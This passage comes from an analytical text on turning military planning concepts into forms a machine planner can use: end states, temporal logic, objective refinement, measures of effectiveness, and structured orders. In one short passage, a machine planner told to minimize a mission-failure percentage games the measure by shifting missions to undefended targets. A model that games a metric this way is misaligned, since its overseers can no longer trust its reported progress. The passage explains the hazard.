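A second way to represent vagueness is as a set of acceptable rankings, here one from each government. In this example the set contains the same information as the incomplete ranking, but it can contain more. Suppose the neighbor would rather see the strait closed than risk any fighting, and ranks the outcomes closed ≻ escorted ≻ open. The two governments now disagree about every pair, so the incomplete ranking is blank and the planner can't discard anything. The set of rankings still shows that escorted is both governments' second choice, which is useful for negotiating a compromise.

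The planner can also test each course of action against every ranking in the set. Sometimes one first step is best under all of them. For example, both governments might want to sweep the outer channel first, the importer for a strike force and the neighbor for convoys. They would then agree on a policy without agreeing on its objective, as Lindblom described.

The third way is to defer the choice and record in the specification who will decide, by when, and what they need to learn first. The governments might agree to choose between open and escorted on day 10, after seeing whether the batteries fire on a trial convoy. Until then, the planner's actions must lead to a state from which one valid plan reaches open and another reaches escorted. Sweeping the outer channel meets this requirement, but bombing the batteries on day 1 does not, because the force can't take the strike back if the neighbor's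 view prevails.

A planner told only to restore shipping as fast as possible might well bomb on day 1, because its specification gives no value to keeping the choice open. But if the opponent lays 20 mines a day, waiting ten days adds 200 mines to the sweep, and the governments should see that figure before they agree to wait.

Vague guidance can be represented as a set of rankings when a coalition disagrees, and as a reserved decision when leaders are waiting to learn more facts or what each option would require. Neither fits a leader who has a complete ranking but doesn't write it down, whether to hide a limit from the enemy or to avoid blame. The written guidance could be identical in all these cases, so a program that has only the text can't determine which case applies.

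## End states as goal conditions

An end state seems the easiest part of operational design to formalize because it is already a list of testable conditions. For the mined strait, the conditions were that merchant ships pass without escort, the missile batteries no longer threaten the channel, and insurers cover the route at ordinary rates. Even if political leaders agree on the list, a programmer still has to know whose end state it is, what evidence would satisfy each condition, and how long the conditions must last.

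### Political and military end states

*AJP-5*, NATO's current planning manual, defines the end state as a political statement of the conditions for "an acceptable concluding situation". The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's top political body, would normally write this statement, preferably well before committing any forces. NATO wants the situation to be "self-regulating", which implies that it should last without NATO troops. The alliance also uses these conditions to decide when to end its activities in the region.

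American staff planners also use a narrower term, the military end state. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Concept for Integrated Campaigning* (2018) proposed defining it as the success criteria for a specific operation, and added that meeting them is not the same as achieving the policy aim. In the strait, the military end state might be batteries out of action and a channel free of mines. The political end state also requires shipowners and insurers to return.

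A force can reach its military end state without reaching the political one. In a Modern War Institute essay, Iain King gives the example of the "Mission Accomplished" proclamation of May 2003, which followed the defeat of Saddam Hussein's army in the field. King argues that the real aim was a satisfactory relationship with Iraq, and that this required an acceptable civic settlement there.

Kendrick (2018), in *Vice Versa*, complained that American doctrine assumed throughout that a military end state leads to a favorable political situation, but was ambiguous about how. The doctrine also didn't define the term. A programmer who enters only the military conditions builds the same assumption into the planner, because the outcome function is again missing.

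### Writing conditions that a program can test

"The batteries no longer threaten the channel" could mean that they have been destroyed, that they have run out of missiles, or that their government has agreed not to fire. An air strike could achieve the first, a blockade the second, and negotiation the third, so the wording determines which plans count as successful. "Ordinary rates" needs a number, such as a premium within 20 percent of its average for the year before the crisis, and a rule about whose quotes count.

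NATO directs staff planners to describe success in measurable terms, but also to word objectives as changes in key audiences, which are harder to observe. The insurance premium is at best an indicator of insurers' confidence, or what doctrine would call a measure of effectiveness.

Once each condition has a test, the programmer can join them into one goal condition:

*G* = *p* ∧ *b* ∧ *r*

Here *p* means that ships pass without escort, *b* that the batteries pose no threat, *r* that rates are ordinary, and ∧ means "and". All three must be true on the same day. Suppose ships pass without escort during a truce from day 10 to day 20, the truce collapses, and the force destroys the batteries on day 30 while shipping is still stopped. A program that marks each condition as met when it first becomes true would count both *p* and *b* as met, although they were never true together.

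### Reaching a condition and keeping it

In the port problem, a plan was valid if its last state satisfied the goal condition. Later states didn't matter, because supplies at a port stay there until somebody loads them. But a strait can close again after it has been opened. Temporal logic, a branch of logic for statements about time, lets a programmer specify when *G* has to be true. It applies to the whole sequence of states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, which can continue after the force's last action.

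| In words | In symbols | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eventually *G* | ◇*G* | *G* is true on at least one day | An aircraft photographs every battery |
| Always *G* | □*G* | *G* is true every day from the start | A port that is open now never closes |
| Eventually always *G* | ◇□*G* | From some day onward, *G* is true every day | The strait reopens and stays open |

"Always *G*" suits deterrence and defense, where the condition already holds. The Joint Chiefs' 2018 concept uses "preserve" for a similar idea, preventing a stable situation from deteriorating. "Always *G*" can't describe reopening the strait, because the strait is closed on day 0 and every plan would fail immediately.

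The difference between the other two forms can reverse the choice of plan. Suppose the force has two ways to open the channel. It can sweep the mines quickly and leave, trusting a small local flotilla to deal with any new ones. Or it can sweep more slowly and keep eight ships on guard. With *G* simplified to "the channel is open" and invented figures, the plans compare as follows:

| | Sweep and leave | Sweep and guard |
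|---|---|---|
| Channel first opens | Day 10 | Day 30 |
| Chance that an open channel closes the next day | 20% | 1% |
| Chance that a closed channel reopens the next day | 5% | 19% |
| Share of days open in the long run | 20% | 95% |
| Expected open days in the first 100 | 21 | 68 |
| Chance of staying open for the 30 days after opening | 0.1% | 74% |

If an open channel closes each day with probability *f* and a closed one reopens with probability *r*, the channel is open for a share *r*/(*f* + *r*) of days in the long run, because closings and reopenings then balance. That share is 0.05/0.25 = 0.20 for sweep and leave, and 0.19/0.20 = 0.95 for sweep and guard.

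Both plans satisfy "eventually *G*". A planner that breaks ties by speed picks sweep and leave, which opens the channel 20 days sooner, but the channel is then closed four days out of five.

Taken literally, a corrected goal of "eventually always *G*" rules out both plans, because it requires the channel to stay open forever after some point. A channel with even a 1% daily chance of closing will close again sooner or later, and has less than a 3% chance of staying open for a full year, so the planner would find no plan. A usable goal needs a duration and a probability, such as "after opening, the channel stays open for 30 days with probability at least 0.7". Of the two plans, only sweep and guard meets this goal.

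The programmer also has to run the simulation past the end of the plan. If the sequence of states stops on the plan's last day, "eventually always *G*" is true whenever *G* is true on that day, so the formula no longer requires *G* to last.

NATO's self-regulating situation is even more demanding. If *L* means that the force has left, the requirement is ◇□(*G* ∧ *L*), or "from some point on, the channel stays open and the force stays away". Sweep and guard cannot meet this requirement because it depends on eight ships staying.

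### The case for a stopping point

As the US Army's chief of staff, General George Casey opened every Pentagon meeting with the senior staff by asking where they were trying to get to. *Where Are We Trying to Get To*, in the Stanford Law Review, takes its title from his question and treats identifying the end state as the critical task for the leader of any organization.

The size of the force depends on whether the guard has an end date. Suppose that a navy can keep only one ship in three at sea over the long run, because the others are in transit, in training or under repair. Guarding the channel for 60 days might take eight ships, all at sea at once. Guarding it indefinitely would then take 24, so staff planners who don't know which task they have could be wrong by a factor of three. The stock of means, *M*, also has to change, because a guard with no end date would eventually use up any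 finite total. The programmer would have to limit the number of ships committed on any one day instead.

An article in War Room (2026) blames the American failure in Vietnam on the lack of a stopping point. The United States was undefeated in every major battle, but its strategy never established defined and feasible outcomes. The article argues that a state can work toward termination criteria, and know when to end a conflict, only after strategists and policymakers have identified political objectives that force can obtain. Vietnam is only one war, however, and its outcome has many explanations. The opponent was fighting without limits, and a clearer end state would not necessarily have been feasible.

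Some critics of end states accept them for limited purposes. Kendrick considers the military end state useful for a single operation and objects only to letting it govern a whole campaign. In *Pure Strategy*, the theorist Everett Dolman keeps measurable end criteria for tactics, partly because each action has to finish on time to fit with the others.

### Politics without a final state

Dolman objects to using such criteria in strategy. He defines strategy as "a plan for attaining continuing advantage" and tells strategists to discard the idea of victory, since states go on dealing with one another after every war. He writes that there is "no so-called end state, no static objective to be reached in politics", in a passage quoted in The Cove's *52 weeks ideas part 5 strategy*. King makes the same point by noting that one can always ask what comes after an end state.

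Dolman illustrates this with the Second World War. In his account, Stalin had shifted his attention from military victory to postwar political dominance by the end of 1943, and later pushed to occupy Berlin quickly for that reason. The United States and the Soviet Union could both have written "Germany is defeated" as their goal condition and met it in 1945, but that condition did not specify who would control Eastern Europe.

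*How Do Wars End*, from the French military research institute IRSEM, supports the milder conclusion that victory is still possible, although battles since the eighteenth century have rarely ended wars and have mostly been steps toward exhausting one side. If that is right, "the enemy army has surrendered" remains a meaningful goal condition, as long as the specification also covers what should follow.

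A richer formal language can handle endlessness as such. "Eventually always *G*" already describes a sequence with no last state. Continuing advantage could be an objective function that scores every day and adds up the scores:

maximize *U*(*s*₁) + *U*(*s*₂) + … + *U*(*s*ₜ)

A planner with this function can sacrifice a good result now for a better one later. Dolman mentions the hustler who fakes incompetence in the early games. A hustler who loses a $10 game to set up a $100 game, then wins it, nets $90, but a specification that required winning every game would rule out the deliberate loss.

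Defining what *U* measures is harder. *JDN 1-19*, a US joint doctrine note, describes states as continually competing for diplomatic, economic and strategic advantage, but a programmer would need to know how much each kind is worth relative to the others. *Competitive Advantage and Rules in Persistent Competitions*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, finds that the concept of advantage is often underdeveloped or confused with a desirable political end state, which makes it a goal condition again. Mezzell and Hutto (2021), in *JDN 2-19*, compared how successive doctrine notes depict military strategy and warned that recent changes risk sacrificing the integration of means and ends to "organizational impulse". An organization that only has to seek advantage could presumably justify most of what it already does.

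### Freedman's question about position

Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy at King's College London, proposed a middle course in *Stop Looking for the Center of Gravity* (2014). He wanted military planners to stop searching for a center of gravity and ask instead, "What is the position we wish to achieve?" A position can be a place on the map, but it can also be more leverage in negotiations or a continuing stake in a power struggle. Freedman concedes that the word means little by itself but considers this an advantage, because people who use it have to explain what they are doing and why. It also allows for conflicts that develop in stages, in which the first move rarely decides the outcome and later moves depend on its effects.

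In formal terms, a position is a state that the planner values for what it makes possible next. Chess programs score a board this way in the middle of a game. Suppose the force could be in one of two positions on day 30. In the first, the channel is open, but the minesweepers are worn out and the allies have closed their ports to the force. In the second, the channel is still closed, but the outer approaches are clear, the allies are helping, and talks have begun. If staff planners estimate the chance of an open strait six months later at 0.3 from the first position and 0.7 from the second, the second is better, even though a goal condition tested on day 30 would select the first.

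Freedman's question therefore fixes a fault in "eventually *G*", and software can use the answer. But the figures 0.3 and 0.7 are still predictions of whether the strait will be open, so the planner has moved the goal condition six months into the future without eliminating it. Someone also has to justify choosing six months.

### Opponents who go on acting

The comparison of the two sweeping plans treated the daily chance of closure as constant, but the opponent decides when to lay mines and may know the force's goal. If the force must keep the channel open for 30 days before it goes home, an opponent who learns of the rule can wait until day 31 to lay mines. King considers an enemy with a fixed end a blessing, because such an enemy is easier to beat.

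A formal language can require that a plan reach and keep *G* against every response on a list, or against the worst of them. The plan then has to be a set of rules for reacting rather than a fixed sequence of actions. This answers the objection only for the responses on the list. The Joint Chiefs' 2018 concept describes a period after the fighting when political stakes expand dramatically, and internal, regional and global actors compete for power in the new order. Some of these actors may not have existed as organized groups when the programmers wrote the list.

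### Revising the end state

The Joint Chiefs also objected that "end state" and "termination criteria" imply "an unrealistically fixed political environment". Current NATO doctrine partly meets this objection by requiring commanders to check continually whether the original end state is still valid and attainable. Staff planners can skip this check, and a machine planner won't make it unless someone specifies it.

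"Eventually *G*" makes the problem worse because no record of failure can prove it false. Even if the strait has been closed for ten years, it might open tomorrow. *Defining Endless Wars* describes a conflict of this kind, in which the United States cannot achieve its counterterrorism objectives against jihadist enemies who cannot defeat it. If the requirement has a deadline, such as "*G* within 180 days", the program can report on day 181 whether the plan has failed.

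A specification can also include triggers for a review. The Joint Chiefs list several, including new policy guidance, an assumption that proves wrong, too little progress and unexpected success. A rule such as "whenever a trigger occurs, political leaders review *G* within ten days" is easy to write in temporal logic. Such a rule can require a timely review, but it can't determine what the new *G* should be.

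### Conditions outside military control

The remaining objection is that armed forces can't bring about many of the conditions in an end state. *The “End State” Fallacy* (Cordesman, 2016, excerpted in Small Wars Journal) argued that the United States and its allies cannot control the end state, and that agreements to end a conflict almost never shape what follows. Cordesman was writing about the wars in Afghanistan, Iraq, Libya, Yemen and Syria. NATO acknowledges part of the difficulty. It assigns some strategic objectives to diplomatic, economic and information efforts, and says that a lasting settlement usually requires both sides to accept the terms.

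Programmers can mark which variables the force controls and write the rest as assumptions, for example "if the opponent signs a cease-fire, the strait stays open". This shows political leaders what the plan depends on, but it also creates a loophole, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. A plan that provokes the opponent into refusing to sign would therefore satisfy the specification. The programmers can close the loophole by making the signature part of the goal, but then the force can't achieve its goal unless the opponent signs.

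## Breaking a political aim into objectives and tasks

A political aim such as restoring trade through a strait is too broad to assign to a squadron, so staff planners break it into objectives, and the objectives into tasks such as destroying a missile battery. Computer scientists call this refinement, which means replacing an objective with more specific ones that together are meant to achieve it. In the late 1980s, RAND, a research institute that works for the US Air Force, developed a military version called strategies-to-tasks.

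### RAND's ladder

RAND's researchers were trying to improve decisions about which forces and weapons to buy. In 1986, a presidential commission had found that there was no rational system for agreeing on a military strategy, the forces to carry it out and the money to pay for them. In *A Framework for Defense Planning*, Kent (1989) urged the Pentagon to give its components guidance in operational terms and to discuss forces rather than hardware.

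Kent and Simons, in *A Framework for Enhancing Operational Capabilities*, illustrate the levels with an example from Cold War Europe. To protect the nation, strategists aim to keep the Soviet Union from dominating Western Europe. That requires a forward defense, which requires control of the air, and one way to gain control of the air is to suppress enemy sorties (flights by individual aircraft). This objective has six tasks: crater the runways, mine the operating surfaces, damage the base's infrastructure, damage aircraft in the open, damage aircraft in shelters, and pin down takeoffs.

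A plan at one level sets the objectives for the level below. In Lykke's model, whether something is an end or a way therefore depends on who is planning. Suppressing sorties is a way for the theater commander and an end for the wing that attacks the airfield.

The Air Force later used the method to plan air campaigns. Planners had traditionally started from a list of possible targets, according to Valente, Gil and Swartout, in *INSPECT*, a 1997 paper about a program that checked air plans for errors. Working that way, they might destroy a bridge that friendly forces would need later. The paper reproduces a ladder from a 1994 work by Todd, shown here with an example of what each link takes for granted:

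| Level | Objective | An assumption behind the link to the level above |
|---|---|---|
| National goal | Maintain survival | |
| National security objective | Deter or defeat aggression | Nothing else threatens survival |
| National military objective | Deter or defeat large-scale regional aggression | Smaller or more distant attacks are not fatal |
| Campaign objective | Attain air superiority | Ground forces can stop the invasion once they are safe from the air |
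| Operational objective | Suppress enemy air-sortie generation | Missiles on the ground do not keep friendly aircraft away |
| Operational task | Destroy key hardened airbase-support facilities | The enemy cannot fly without those facilities |

The first two columns are Todd's, and the assumptions are illustrations. Todd added an operational concept at the bottom. In it, F-15E fighter-bombers carry laser-guided bombs, and tankers and radar aircraft support them.

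Linking tasks to objectives, and objectives to the political aim, explains why a pilot is flying a mission, but it doesn't show that the mission is enough to achieve the objective. Kent and Simons expect the tasks to achieve the objective "collectively" and leave the commander to decide how much effort each task gets. A planning program needs a way to test whether the tasks together would achieve the objective.

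### When the lower objectives are enough

Requirements engineers, who work out what software must do before anyone writes it, have such a test. According to van Lamsweerde, in *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*, a set of subgoals *S*₁, …, *S*ₙ is complete for a goal *G* if:

*S*₁, …, *S*ₙ, *D* ⊨ *G*

Here *D* stands for what the engineers take to be true of the world, and ⊨ means "guarantees". *G* is true in every situation where all the statements on the left are true.

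In the mined strait, let *p* again mean that merchant ships pass without escort and *b* that the batteries pose no threat, and let *m* mean that the channel is free of mines. Staff planners might refine *p* into *m* and *b*. A program tests this refinement by searching for a counterexample, a situation in which *m*, *b* and *D* are true but *p* is false. It soon finds one in which the channel is clear and the batteries pose no threat, but the ships stay in port because nobody will insure them at a price the owners can afford.

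As van Lamsweerde notes, a counterexample can suggest a missing subgoal. Here the planners could add *r*, that insurers cover the route at ordinary rates, and put one more statement in *D*:

(*m* ∧ *b* ∧ *r*) → *p*

This means that if all three conditions hold, shipowners will send their ships. The refinement is now complete, but the force can't order shipowners to sail or insurers to cut their rates. Van Lamsweerde's earlier survey, *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, makes a similar distinction between requirements, which the software is responsible for, and assumptions, which it can't enforce.

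Completeness is also easy to fake. If a programmer adds "if the squadron destroys the airbase facilities, the nation survives" to *D*, Todd's whole ladder passes the test. The test is still useful because the programmer has to write that assumption down, so other people can see it and object.

A correct refinement must meet two further conditions. The first is consistency, meaning that the subgoals and *D* can all be true together. Otherwise a contradictory plan would pass automatically, because a contradiction logically implies every statement. A plan can be impossible even when each of its branches is sound alone. In the bridge example, one branch requires the bridge to be down on day 5, another requires tanks to cross it on day 6, and *D* includes the fact that nobody can rebuild it overnight.

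The refinement must also be minimal, so that removing any subgoal would break the guarantee. Kent and Simons list six airfield tasks, but if craters alone would stop all flying, the other five are unnecessary. Engineers avoid this ambiguity by marking whether subgoals are all needed or are alternatives, which a program cannot determine from a plain list of tasks.

Some goals don't fit the strict test. Nobody can prove, for example, that a set of deployments will deter an attack. For such goals, van Lamsweerde describes a weaker relation, in which each subgoal contributes positively or negatively to the parent goal and the subgoals together are expected to achieve it within acceptable limits. This relation suits the upper rungs of Todd's ladder better, but the program can then report only that a plan supports its goal.

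### What happens when an assumption is wrong

Engineers can derive every step correctly and still build something dangerous if one of their assumptions is false. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde gives the example of a car that releases its own handbrake when the driver wants to start. The software can't detect what the driver wants, so the designers assume that a driver who wants to start presses the accelerator, and that the motor speeds up only when someone presses it. They then program the brake to release when the motor speeds up. But the air conditioner also speeds up the motor, so on a hot day the brake could release while the driver is waiting on a hill.

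He suggests that a similar mistake might explain a serious accident at Warsaw airport, where an Airbus A320 landed in the rain. The braking logic may have relied on the assumption that an aircraft's wheels turn if and only if it is moving along the runway. But on a film of water, an aircraft can slide with its wheels barely turning.

The link between the bottom two levels of Todd's ladder could fail in the same way. If the enemy can fly from highways, the squadron may destroy every facility on its list without stopping enemy sorties. A program that checks only whether the facilities are destroyed would report success.

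Van Lamsweerde recommends looking for such failures deliberately. Engineers take each low-level goal, assume it fails, and work backward to conditions that could cause the failure. They estimate how likely and how harmful each condition is, then add countermeasures for the worst. Meiser's theories of failure serve much the same purpose in strategy. The search can be complete only relative to what the engineers know about the world, so it would miss highway strips they didn't know the enemy had.

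### How weak links compound

Todd's ladder has six rungs and therefore five links. Suppose that each link holds with probability 0.9, given that the links below it have held. The probability that all five hold is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

A staff planner who is fairly confident of every step should therefore expect the whole argument to fail about four times in ten. Each step would need a probability of about 0.98 for the whole argument to hold with probability 0.9.

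Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if they are conditional in this way or the links are independent. If the planner knows only that each link taken alone holds nine times in ten, the probability that the whole chain holds could be anywhere from 0.5, if the failures never coincide, to 0.9, if they always do. One bad intelligence report could easily break several links at once.

Backups make the chain much more reliable. If every link had a second, independent way of holding, also with probability 0.9, each link would fail one time in a hundred and the chain would hold with probability 0.95. This is a reason to damage aircraft as well as runways, even though a strict minimality check would mark one of the two tasks as unnecessary.

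The nation may survive for other reasons, so 0.59 is not the probability that it survives. The figure also can't fairly be used to compare plans written in different detail. If a second planner describes the same campaign with only two links and gives each 0.9, the result is 0.81, even though the campaign hasn't improved. A program that compared plans this way would rank them higher for leaving out steps.

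### Lines of effort

RAND's ladder arranges objectives by level of command, whereas a line of effort arranges them by purpose, so it can run across commands and civilian agencies. *Realizing Operational Planning and Assessment in the Twenty-First-Century Air Operations Center* (Thompson, 2013) defines a line of effort more strictly than most, as a causal chain of actions, effects and objectives that leads to an end-state condition. Thompson gives each military end-state condition its own line and assigns each objective on it to one commander.

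For the strait, the line "restore commercial confidence" might run as follows:

sweep the channel → a trial convoy passes safely → insurers cut their rates → merchant ships sail without escort

A standard pattern in requirements engineering breaks down a goal by adding an intermediate milestone. If a swept channel always leads to a safe convoy, and a safe convoy always leads to lower rates, then a swept channel always leads to lower rates. The deadlines for each step add up, so if the convoy passes within 10 days of the sweep, rates fall within 20 days after that, and ships sail within another 30, the whole sequence takes at most 60 days.

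The word "always" sets a condition that is hard to meet, because a safe convoy may persuade insurers only if the batteries have also been silent, and silencing them belongs to a different line. Thompson's diagrams show such dependencies as arrows between lines, including arrows from diplomatic or economic lines to military ones. A program that checked each line separately would miss them and could, for example, approve a schedule in which the convoy sails in week 2 and the strikes on the batteries begin in week 3.

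Staff planners also lose track of the links once operations start. Thompson knew of no software in use that connected each mission to its objectives, its targets and the things it was meant to affect. Air operations centers instead added officers, nicknamed "football carriers", to follow each day's orders from the commander's intent to the assessment of results. Thompson also complained that "operational objective", "tactical objective" and "tactical task" had no formal definitions.

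### Measures that take over from the objective

During an operation, staff planners need evidence that the links are holding. A measure of performance shows whether the force carried out a task, and a measure of effectiveness shows whether the task is having the intended result. Colborg (2010), in *Operations Assessment in Decision Point Development*, gives an example from an air campaign:

| Level | Aim | Measure |
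|---|---|---|
| Operational objective | Gain and maintain air and space superiority | Success indicator: superiority over four zones in a set order, and over the whole country by day 10 |
| Tactical objective | Disrupt, then destroy, the enemy's air defenses | Measure of effectiveness: by day 5, the defenses spoil fewer than 10% of missions in two of the zones |
| Tactical task | Destroy the command centers in those two zones by day 5 | Measure of performance: missile batteries and fighters are operating without central direction |

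The categories are less distinct than their names. The example counts batteries that have lost central direction as performance, but that loss is already an effect on the enemy.

The 10% threshold also shows how a commander can meet a measure without achieving the objective behind it. Suppose the force flies 100 missions a day in the two zones. Thirty go to heavily defended targets, and the defenses defeat half of those, or 15% of the total. If the commander moves 20 of the 30 to undefended targets, only five missions fail. The measure drops to 5% and passes, although the defenses are as strong as before. A commander might do this to look successful, and a machine planner told to minimize the percentage would do it because nothing in its specification penalizes the switch.

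The body count in Vietnam is the best-known military case. In a war without a front line, American commanders used the number of enemy dead as a leading measure of progress. Superiors judged units partly by their counts, which gave officers a reason to inflate them, and some units counted dead civilians as enemy fighters. Even an accurate count would have been a poor measure of whether South Vietnam could survive, because North Vietnam kept replacing its losses.

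Doing without measures of effectiveness also causes problems. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Thompson, slow assessment of the air attacks left the land commander unsure of the strength and movement of the Iraqi forces ahead. The commander had to switch to a much less efficient advance, moving forward until the troops met the enemy. But measuring effectiveness is laborious. Colborg quotes an estimate that assessment teams spend 90% of their time gathering and managing data and 10% working out what the data mean.

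### Effects-based operations

The most ambitious attempt to make the causal links explicit was the doctrine of effects-based operations. Its planners started from the effect they wanted on the enemy and worked back to an action, which might not involve destroying anything. David Deptula, the principal attack planner for the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, put a column labeled "effects" in his first attack plan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Assault on EBO* (2013). The aim was to leave Iraqi forces unable to operate, whether or not their equipment survived. Some power plant operators shut down their plants to avoid being bombed, which cut the electricity without a strike.

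US Joint Forces Command, then responsible for developing new concepts for all the services, took up the idea after 1999. It added two analytical methods, operational net assessment and system-of-systems analysis, which used computer models to make planning more precise. In the terms used above, the staff was trying to write down *D* for an entire enemy society.

General James Mattis of the Marine Corps took over the command in November 2007 and ended the effort on 14 August 2008. His *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations* states that the command will no longer "use, sponsor, or export" the terms and concepts. The order covered the command's training, doctrine work and support for officers' education. The joint manuals, which used "effects" in the looser sense of desired outcomes, remained authoritative.

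Mattis objected that the approach assumed unattainable knowledge of the enemy and treated war as predictable even though the enemy has free will. He also thought it encouraged headquarters to micromanage and obscured clear orders with jargon. His main example was Israel's 2006 war against Hezbollah in Lebanon. Some Israeli officers had come to believe that precise air attacks on critical systems could immobilize an enemy with little or no need for ground troops. Mattis acknowledged that Israel performed poorly for several reasons, but cited postwar assessments that listed overreliance on effects-based ideas as one of the main ones.

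He still thought the method had helped with "closed systems" such as power grids, roads and railways, where planners can measure the effects of an attack. An engineer can calculate which substations to disable to black out a radar site, but no one can similarly calculate whether the blackout will make a government negotiate.

Defenders replied that Mattis had condemned a distortion of the concept. Deptula said that Joint Forces Command had turned a way of thinking into a checklist with dozens of steps. Two Air Force colonels, Carpenter and Andrews, blamed the command for burdening a useful concept with "an unworkable software approach to war". *Maligned and misunderstood* (Armed Forces Journal, 2009) likewise argued that the original principles had never required perfect intelligence. Air & Space Forces Magazine, published by an association that supports the Air Force, adds that advocates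 of ground forces opposed the concept because they saw it as a threat to their budgets.

The 1991 war doesn't settle the dispute, because the air campaign did great damage but the coalition still sent in an army. Mattis cites the war as evidence that precision strikes are ineffective alone, while the magazine cites it as a triumph because 38 days of air attack left only four days of work for the ground offensive.

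The two sides nearly agree on the point that matters most for a machine planner. Mattis rejects models that claim to predict how an enemy's leaders and society will react, and Deptula's side disowns the modeling that the command added. The concept remained in Air Force doctrine as "a way of thinking", without a model that a program could run.

Mattis wanted to return to clear commander's intent and a plain statement of ends, ways and means. That shortens the orders, but the plan still depends on the same causal links. If a captain is told to silence the batteries so that trade can resume, the plan works only if shipowners sail afterward, whether or not anyone has written that down.

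## Formal languages for objectives and commander's intent

A program can check the links in a plan only if it can interpret the objectives they connect. In the mid-1990s, the US Air Force's planning software stored each objective as plain text, so it could display "Gain air superiority in the western region" but do nothing else with the sentence. Since then, some researchers have asked officers to write objectives and orders in a restricted language, and others have built software to interpret ordinary prose.

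### Objectives as verbs and roles

The University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute developed INSPECT, the program that checked air plans for errors. Its designers worked with Checkmate, a group of air planners at the Pentagon. The designers thought free English was too difficult for a program to interpret, but the planners did not want to write their objectives very differently. As a compromise, *A representation and library for objectives in air campaign plans* (Valente, Swartout and Gil, 1996) proposed a more structured way to record what the planners already wrote.

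The structure is a case grammar, which treats a sentence as a verb plus a few roles, such as the thing acted on. It suited air plans because their objectives were repetitive. *On the Role of Humans in Enterprise Control Systems* (Valente, Blythe and colleagues, 1999) reported that planners used fewer than 30 verbs and that each verb restricted what could follow it. "Destroy", for example, usually took a physical object such as a missile launch site. Other phrases set limits on time, area or resources.

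One of their examples is "Destroy petroleum distribution facilities before the 15th day of the campaign". It breaks down as follows:

| Slot | Entry |
|---|---|
| Verb | Destroy |
| Object | Petroleum distribution facilities (a type of physical object) |
| Time limit | Before day 15 |
| Area limit | None |
| Resource limit | None |

A programmer could turn this into a goal condition, with *P* as the set of facilities:

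for every *x* in *P*, *x* is destroyed by the end of day 14

The sentence doesn't specify which facilities belong to *P*. Without an area limit, *P* could include depots that friendly forces will need later. The sentence also doesn't define how much damage counts as destruction, so a depot with one working pump might or might not count as destroyed. But the empty slots show the staff planner where to add detail. A plan editor suggested valid ways to finish each sentence as the planner typed, though planners could still enter free text.

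The grammar also changed how the experts thought objectives should be written. They agreed to ban "conduct operations", which had been a common objective, because nearly everything in an air campaign counts as conducting operations. Nearly every plan would satisfy it as a goal condition, so it can't help anyone choose between plans.

According to Valente and colleagues, the designers offered the experts six possible jobs for the program, and the experts chose consistency checking. The experts saw enforcing doctrine as a potential quagmire, and the information needed to check rules of engagement was not readily available online. The designers had expected them to want help ranking targets, but the experts doubted that anyone could explain how targets were ranked. Interviews months later revealed that a target's priority came from the objectives it served. A program would therefore need information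 about an attack's purpose to assess its importance.

INSPECT looked for errors such as these:

- an objective with no parent, or with no children although it is above the lowest level
- an objective with too many parents, which suggests that it is too general or that the planner drew the links to show priority
- a plan with no objective for one of the basic tenets of air power, such as protecting the force
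- objectives whose required sequences contradict one another
- an objective for which no suitable aircraft is available
- a parent more specific than its child, as if "gain air superiority in the western region" sat above "gain air superiority"

The experts had suggested these checks with novices in mind, but INSPECT found unintentional errors in every plan the experts had written. The plans typically had hundreds or thousands of elements, so a person could easily miss a broken link. Valente and colleagues don't count the errors or say how much harm they would have done.

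None of the checks on this list tests whether the lower objectives would achieve the higher one. A plan that put "destroy petroleum distribution facilities" under "protect friendly airfields" could pass every check even if the enemy had enough fuel at its bases for a month of attacks.

The designers later built a tool that let officers add their own checks. In a trial at Fort Leavenworth, four Army officers with a day's training added more checks, faster and with fewer errors, when they used the tool. One check tested whether friendly forces outnumbered the enemy by enough for each task. The tool prompted the officer to specify how to estimate the required and available force ratios, so the officer still supplied the military judgment.

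### Orders for simulated commanders

An operations order is harder to formalize than a list of objectives. *Communication Mission-Type Orders to Virtual Commanders* (Kleiner, Carey and Beach, 1998) describes a military simulation in which programs commanded some of the units. Software could translate structured messages, such as a request for artillery fire, directly into the simulation's language, but not the central part of an order, where a commander explains intent and priorities. That part relied on ordinary language, local vocabulary and knowledge of the situation. For a 1997 demonstration, people who understood both the simulation and military operations had to translate the orders by hand.

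Kleiner and colleagues proposed that commanders use doctrinal terms as defined. A commander who tells a brigade to attack aggressively to "seize and secure" a hill could drop "aggressively", since every attack should be aggressive, and "secure", since seizing already includes it. Commanders also mixed "defeat" with "destroy", whose different meanings require different things of subordinates.

As a demonstration, they cut a corps commander's intent from an exercise set in Korea from 417 words to 214. They then reduced it to a table of fewer than 100 words, with columns for who, what, when, where and why. The example suggests that doctrinal terms restrict the content of an order as well as the commander's style, though they held that the terms restrict only style.

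In the original, destroying the enemy's artillery and air defenses was critical to countering its center of gravity, but in the 214-word version they are the center of gravity. Both prose versions include a warning about chemical attack, which the table omits. They also include the plan for a South Korean corps to pass through to the north and restore the prewar demarcation line, which is the closest the commander comes to a political purpose. The table omits this too, and gives linking up with an allied army as the reason for the corps's attack.

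The "why" column consists mostly of further tasks, such as link up, protect, secure and destroy. If the enemy retreated before the two forces met, a commander who had read the original could skip the encirclement and concentrate on getting the South Koreans north. A program with only the table would have no reason to stop heading for the link-up point.

Kleiner and colleagues note that human subordinates should receive their orders face to face, when the commander can add emphasis and personality. A program has no such conversation with the commander. They also rejected a more rigid scheme, in which commanders would write orders as strings of standard training tasks, because Army doctrine favors telling subordinates what to do without prescribing how.

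Battle Management Language, a proposed standard for orders and reports, is built on the same five questions. Tolk, Hieb and colleagues (2005), in *Developing a Coalition Battle Management Language to facilitate Interoperability*, wanted it to connect allied command systems with simulations for training and rehearsal. In simplified form, an order for the mined strait might read:

```
Task 1
Who:    minesweeper squadron
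What:   clear mines
Where:  outer channel
When:   start day 3, finish by day 6
Why:    enable Task 2 (Convoy 1 passes through the strait)
```

The "why" refers to another task, which can have its own "why", so the references could eventually lead to the end state. If the commander cancels the convoy, a program can follow the reference and report that the sweep has lost its purpose. But if the convoy takes the inner channel instead, the program can't work out that the squadron should move, because the order doesn't state how sweeping the outer channel was supposed to help.

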